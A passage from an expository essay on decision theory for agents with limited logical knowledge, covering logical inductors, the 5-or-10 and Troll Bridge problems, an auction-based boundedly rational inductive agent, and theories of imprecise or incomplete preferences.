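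The logical induction criterion weakens the classic requirement that an agent's probabilities never lead it to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Meeting that requirement takes logical omniscience. A logical inductor may accept some losing bets, as long as no efficient program can keep finding them and profit without limit.

A trader can profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but can't prove or disprove either one alone. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays 5 dollars. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars under every remaining labelling.

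Some statements are about the prices themselves, such as the statement χ, "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". Traders should buy χ at any price below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it is then false. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

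### What the prices learn, and at what cost

Every guarantee is proved by showing that some efficient trader could exploit prices that lacked the property. For example, the price of each statement must converge. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising back above 60, a trader who never held more than one share could buy low and sell high, earning at least 20 cents on each swing and an unlimited amount in total. The limiting prices also satisfy the laws of probability, so theorems converge to 1, refutable statements converge to 0, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive statements is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

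The more useful guarantees apply before the proofs are found. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the prices come to give each one a high probability promptly, however long its proof is. If the pattern of true and false statements in a series looks random to every reasoner with similar computing power, the prices approach the frequency of true ones. For example, assuming that nobody can efficiently predict the digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

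The price of "the nth digit is even" should likewise approach 50 cents. At that price, A returns 1 in the opening case, as it would for a fair coin. But the guarantee doesn't specify how large n must be, so the price may not yet be near 50 cents at the millionth digit.

The consistency of Peano arithmetic is different because the system can neither prove nor refute it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of such a statement settles strictly between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, action 1 gives 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and action 2 always gives 5. An agent that uses this price as its probability can weigh the risk, but it might still take the 5 because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the price settles above 0.5.

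Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such prices. It lists all the efficient traders and admits more of them each day. It gives each one a limited budget and a weight that decreases down the list, then combines their orders into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large trader could too, but the prices prevent this.

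The algorithm is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". There is also no general way to compute how long a logical inductor will take to recognise a theorem. If one could calculate a day by which the price of any provable statement must have passed 99 cents, and a day for every higher threshold, one could find out whether a statement was provable by checking whether its price had failed to pass one of these thresholds by the calculated day. No program can decide provability for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related criticism that the theory provides no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

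A logical inductor also has no mechanism for concentrating its computation on the one digit that matters to A. Horvitz and Klein's agent, by contrast, could compare the value of more searching with the loss from delay.

### Estimates that nothing corrects

Suppose an agent with a logical inductor faces the 5-or-10 problem every day. It estimates its expected utility if it returns 1 and if it returns 2, then takes the action with the higher estimate. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that the agent may not learn to return 2, the better action.

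The trouble comes from conditional bets, which lapse if their condition fails. Suppose the market's estimates are 5 for action 1 and only 1 for action 2. A trader that bets that action 2 would bring less than 2 helps keep the second estimate low. The agent takes action 1, so the bet lapses and the trader loses nothing. Another trader may correctly bet that action 2 would bring 10, but its bets lapse too, so it never earns the money it needs to move the price. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion even though the agent takes action 1 every day and gets only 5.

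This is the same problem as the misleading probability function in the 2010 discussion. The logical inductor's strong guarantees don't prevent it, because the inductor eventually gives a false statement a probability of 0, and probabilities conditional on that statement can then take almost any value. Slepnev commented that agents with a halting oracle avoid the problem, so it may come from approximating the ideal agent rather than from the ideal itself, though only the approximation can run on a computer.

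One remedy is to explore. If the agent acts at random in 1% of rounds, it will sometimes return 2, and whoever bet on a low utility will then lose money. In the 5-or-10 problem, exploring lowers the average utility only slightly, from 10 to 9.975 once the agent has learned the right action, because half of its random actions are wrong. In other settings one random action might be disastrous, and an agent that faces a decision only once can't learn from exploring.

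The other obstacle Garrabrant identifies is that such an agent can't be updateless about computations, so Dai's question about keeping a deal that depends on a digit of pi remains open for logical inductors.

### Troll Bridge

Exploration and the chicken rule both make an agent take actions it has no good reason to take. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows how this can lead an agent to reject the better action.

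An agent can cross a bridge, for a utility of 10, or wade through a stream, for a utility of 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll under the bridge will blow it up, and the agent will get −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. As in the earlier consistency example, an agent that relies on proofs in Peano arithmetic proves that crossing, the better action, would turn out badly, so it wades.

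The probabilistic version is more troubling, because here the agent should be able to weigh the risk. This agent gives every refutable statement a probability of 0. If it gives "I cross" a probability of 0, it crosses, which is a form of the chicken rule. It treats wading in the same way, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent can then reason as follows:

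1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing brings −10, and suppose I cross.
2. My probabilities respect proofs, so I expected −10 from crossing and 0 from wading.
3. I can't have crossed because it looked better, so I crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll therefore blew up the bridge, and crossing did bring −10.

So if there is a proof that crossing brings −10, then crossing brings −10. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and the agent finds it and wades.

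If the agent were 99% sure that it would cross for a good reason, crossing should be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But the proof makes the agent certain that crossing would cause the explosion. It would wade even if the explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001, since any loss is worse than 0.

Exploration fails in the same way if the troll also punishes random crossings. The agent can prove that if crossing is provably bad, it would cross only at random or because of the chicken rule. Demski claims that an exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then find the proof and stop crossing.

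He doesn't give the proof for that case, and readers questioned it. One pointed out that the argument seems to assume the agent finds everything provable, whereas a limited agent might miss the step it needs. Another asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth strongly favoured crossing. The answer may depend on whether a price jumps to 1 dollar as soon as a proof appears or traders have to move it there. The result is therefore much less secure for logical inductors than for the idealised agents.

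A reader also defended the agent's reasoning, arguing that to cross, the agent must have proved that crossing is wise. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied with an analogy to chess. A player who considers an unusual move should work out where it leads, and not assume that only a mad player would make it and that such a player would go on to play badly. Otherwise the reasoning may be circular, with the player avoiding the move only because it looks mad and thinking it mad only because they avoid it.

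An agent that learns only from rewards isn't vulnerable to this argument, because it ignores proofs about itself. If it starts out optimistic enough about the bridge, it crosses and keeps crossing. The problem is hard to escape for agents that do reason about themselves, because they need the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but having the rule makes them vulnerable to the proof above.

### Making promises and keeping them

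*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from the rewards that the agent actually receives. In each round t, the agent chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options that the agent did not take, so it needs no account of what they would have brought.

They have a good reason to avoid that question. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program would choose the 0.5, and 0 if it wouldn't. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to take, and therefore that the other was better. This contradicts the requirement that it always take the better option, so no deterministic agent can meet the usual standard here.

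In their theory, the agent chooses an option each round and estimates the reward it will get, e_t. It considers a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, h_t. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions.

Its estimates must not be too high on average. The average of e_t − r_t over the first T rounds may be positive, but as T grows it must eventually stay below any given positive number, however small.

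The other condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. If a hypothesis does this in only finitely many rounds, the agent owes it nothing. If it does so infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent has to follow its recommendation in some set of test rounds, M, and keep a record of how it did:

record = Σ (r_t − h_t), over the rounds t in M so far

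This record must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the higher promise. The agent can therefore reject higher promises forever only if the hypothesis repeatedly falls short of what it promised when tested.

Neither condition is enough alone. An agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, whatever it chose, or ensure that no hypothesis ever promised more than its estimate by always estimating 1. Together, the conditions force it to find the best promise it can rely on and to earn at least that much on average.

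### Ten rounds of an auction

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. In one of their examples, hypothesis number i gets 1/(n × i²) in round n.

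In the 5-or-10 problem with the utilities divided by ten, suppose hypothesis 1 recommends action 1 and promises 0.9, although the action yields only 0.5. Hypothesis 2 recommends action 2 and correctly promises 1. Both start with nothing, and hypothesis 1 wins the opening tie.

| Round | Bid of hypothesis 1 | Bid of hypothesis 2 | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
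| 7 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |

From round 2 to round 7, hypothesis 1 pays 0.9 each time and gets back 0.5, so its wealth falls, while hypothesis 2 saves its smaller allowance. In round 9, hypothesis 2 can outbid hypothesis 1, and it earns enough to bid its full promise from then on. Hypothesis 1 never promises more than 0.9, so the agent returns 2 forever.

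A pessimistic trader could keep a logical inductor's estimate of action 2 low without ever losing money. A pessimistic hypothesis can't do this in the auction, because it can influence the agent only by predicting a higher reward for another action, and it loses money if the reward falls short. AIXItl and the lower-bound agent also act on the highest claim they can trust, but they require a proof of the claim, while the auction agent relies on the hypothesis's past record.

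Each hypothesis's allowance must add up to infinity over time, so that even one with a terrible record eventually gets another chance. But the total allowance across all hypotheses, averaged over the rounds, must shrink to zero. Since no bidder's wealth falls below zero, the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, so its average overestimation also shrinks to zero. In the example, the estimates exceed the rewards by about 1.77 in total over ten rounds and match them exactly afterwards.

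Tests of bad hypotheses also become rare. In a million rounds, hypothesis 1 receives an allowance of about 14.4. If it always promised 1 and delivered 0 while an accurate rival bid 0.5, it would lose at least 0.5 of its allowance with each win, so it could win only about 30 times. The agent keeps exploring without making random choices, and it loses less reward to exploration over time.

It is less clear what this agent would do at Troll Bridge. If the bridge held whenever the agent followed a hypothesis that recommended crossing, the agent would receive the reward the hypothesis promised, and a proof of disaster could not outbid it. If the troll treated following the highest bidder as a dumb reason, the agent would learn to wade, this time because crossing had actually caused explosions.

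### What such an agent can count on

One guarantee resembles the result for proved lower bounds. If some option in every round yields a reward of at least L_t, and an efficient program can identify that option and calculate L_t, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of L_t. This is because a hypothesis that recommends the option and estimates its reward as L_t never overestimates, so its record never falls and the agent can reject it only finitely many times.

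The agent therefore learns to take the 0.5 in the contradictory problem above. If it faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, it learns to take only the opaque box.

Another guarantee covers payoffs that only look random. In one example, the agent chooses each round between a known amount x_t and a payoff equal to a distant binary digit of pi. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to take the digit when x_t is below ½ and the known amount when x_t is above ½. If the opening case recurred with ever more distant digits whose parity the agent couldn't predict, its average utility would come to at least 5, the expected utility of returning 1.

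The promises are essential because an agent that just followed whichever policy had earned the most when tested could choose the worse one. Suppose the options alternate between {0.3, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.9}, and the agent receives whatever number it picks. One policy always picks the larger number, and another always picks the smaller. If the agent happens to test the better policy only on the first pair and the worse policy on the second, the better policy earns 0.4 and the worse earns 0.6. With promises, the agent compares what each policy earns with what it promised for that round, so the better policy can promise 0.9 on the second pair and earn it.

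Random testing would also remove this bias, and some learning theories use it to minimise regret, the difference between what the agent got and what another choice would have brought. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can be the wrong aim. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, option 1 pays 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the probability that the agent takes option 1, and option 2 pays 0.25p more. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1 in that round. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but gets only 0.25.

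The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses the theory covers, but only a little more. If it ran within the same time limit, one of the hypotheses could compute the agent's choice and recommend a different option with an estimated reward of 1. The agent would never take that option, so it could never test the hypothesis.

All the guarantees apply to an endless series of decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues don't claim to know the right odds for a single bet on an unproved conjecture, and argue that no theory could provide them in general. In the opening case, A returns a number once, so it would need experience with similar problems before the theory could help it.

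### Almost any agreement will do

When two of these agents play each other, each gets in the long run at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee with a single fixed action whatever the other does. The theory rules out very little else. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose play comes as close to that pattern as one likes.

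In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting guarantees a payoff of at least 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so the agents can learn to cooperate. Each agent tries to maximise only its reward in the current round, so the threat of later punishment doesn't explain their cooperation. They can also settle near the unequal arrangement from the previous section, because its expected payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4 are both greater than 1.

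If two agents divide 10 dollars, neither can guarantee itself anything, because the other might demand all 10, so any division that gives both something is possible. Suppose they demand 7 and 3 in 98% of rounds and use the rest for tests. The agent that usually gets 3 estimates that it will receive 2.50, and it averages at least 2.94. A hypothesis recommends demanding 5 and predicts a payoff of 5. The agent tests this recommendation only in rounds when the other demands 10, so it gets nothing. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 5, and the agent keeps rejecting it, as the theory requires.

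The tests are unfair because the advice, which would also fail in an ordinary round where the other player demands 7, would work in a round where that player demanded 5. The agent never learns this because, in the proof, the two players coordinate their tests and punishments in a way that the hypotheses can't predict. The desired pattern is built into both agents from the start, so the theorem shows that the pattern is compatible with this kind of rationality, but not that two agents designed separately would find it. They might settle on a different pattern, or have trouble settling at all. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of play converge to the equilibria that game theorists usually study.

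This is the best evidence so far against the strong form of the 2010 conjecture. The theory gives a reasonable account of how an agent should choose when it can't prove what its options are worth, provided it can learn from many decisions. But it also permits divisions of 7 and 3, 5 and 5, and 9.99 and 0.01, much as Tennenholtz's theorem does for program games. A stricter standard of rationality might exclude some of these divisions, but it would have to include something that favours one over another, and nothing in the problem of estimating a digit of pi seems to provide that.

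### Estimates too coarse to compare

Each of these agents assigns a single number to whatever it considers. Other theories allow estimates so rough that the agent can't rank some options. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (2023), for example, lets an agent assert a preference only when an observation or computation supports it. It also derives a preference between two complex options from preferences between their parts.

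In a related theory, an agent can measure utility only to a limited precision. The agent uses a best and a worst outcome as benchmarks. To measure an outcome y, it looks for a probability λ such that it is indifferent between y and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability λ and the worst otherwise. It tries probabilities with one decimal place, then two, and so on up to a fixed limit. If y matches a gamble at 0.83, two places are enough. If an outcome matches no gamble even at that limit, the agent knows only a lower and an upper bound on its utility. It can rank two such outcomes only if their ranges don't overlap.

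Combining outcomes requires even more precision. A 25% chance of y, with the worst outcome otherwise, is worth 0.25 × 0.83 = 0.2075 on this scale, which takes four decimal places. An agent limited to two decimal places can assign an exact value to y but not to this gamble.

This may explain a form of the Allais paradox that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Most participants preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. In ordinary expected utility theory, dividing both probabilities by four can't reverse a preference. But suppose a person values 3,000 at 0.83, on a scale where nothing is worth 0 and 4,000 is worth 1. With two decimal places, they can tell that the certain 3,000 is better than an 80% chance of 4,000, but they can't rank the other pair, so either choice is consistent with what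 they know. With three or more places, they can rank the second pair too, and the common choice again conflicts with the theory. With no limit on precision, the theory becomes essentially the ordinary one.

The same thing can happen to A. Suppose it knows only that the probability of an even digit is between 0.4 and 0.5. Action 1 is then worth between 4 and 5, and action 2 between 4.5 and 4.8, so either could be better. If A narrows the range to between 0.49 and 0.50, action 1 is worth at least 4.9 and action 2 at most 4.53, so A should return 1.

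*Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) attributes such gaps to the complexity of the options. For a simple option, the agent can name a guaranteed payment it considers equally good. It can only place a more complex option between simpler ones it understands, much as the interval agents of 2012 placed utilities between proved bounds.

An agent still has to act when it can't rank its options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers an agent that can leave a choice between two options to a second agent. The second agent can't distinguish the options if their values differ by σ or less. In the paper's theory, the result is then a set containing both values, each reduced by a penalty of at most σ for the imprecision. If the options are worth 5 and 4.9, σ is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.1, the result is {4.9, 4.8}. Comparing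 that set with a single number requires a further rule.

One can often represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, where the agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. This makes deciding more like bargaining, because the agent is formally like a group that acts only when all its members agree. When the functions disagree, the agent needs a way to choose among the options for which no alternative is ranked higher by every function. Maximizing the Nash product is one way, but the agent must still decide which outcome counts as disagreement and how much weight to give each function.
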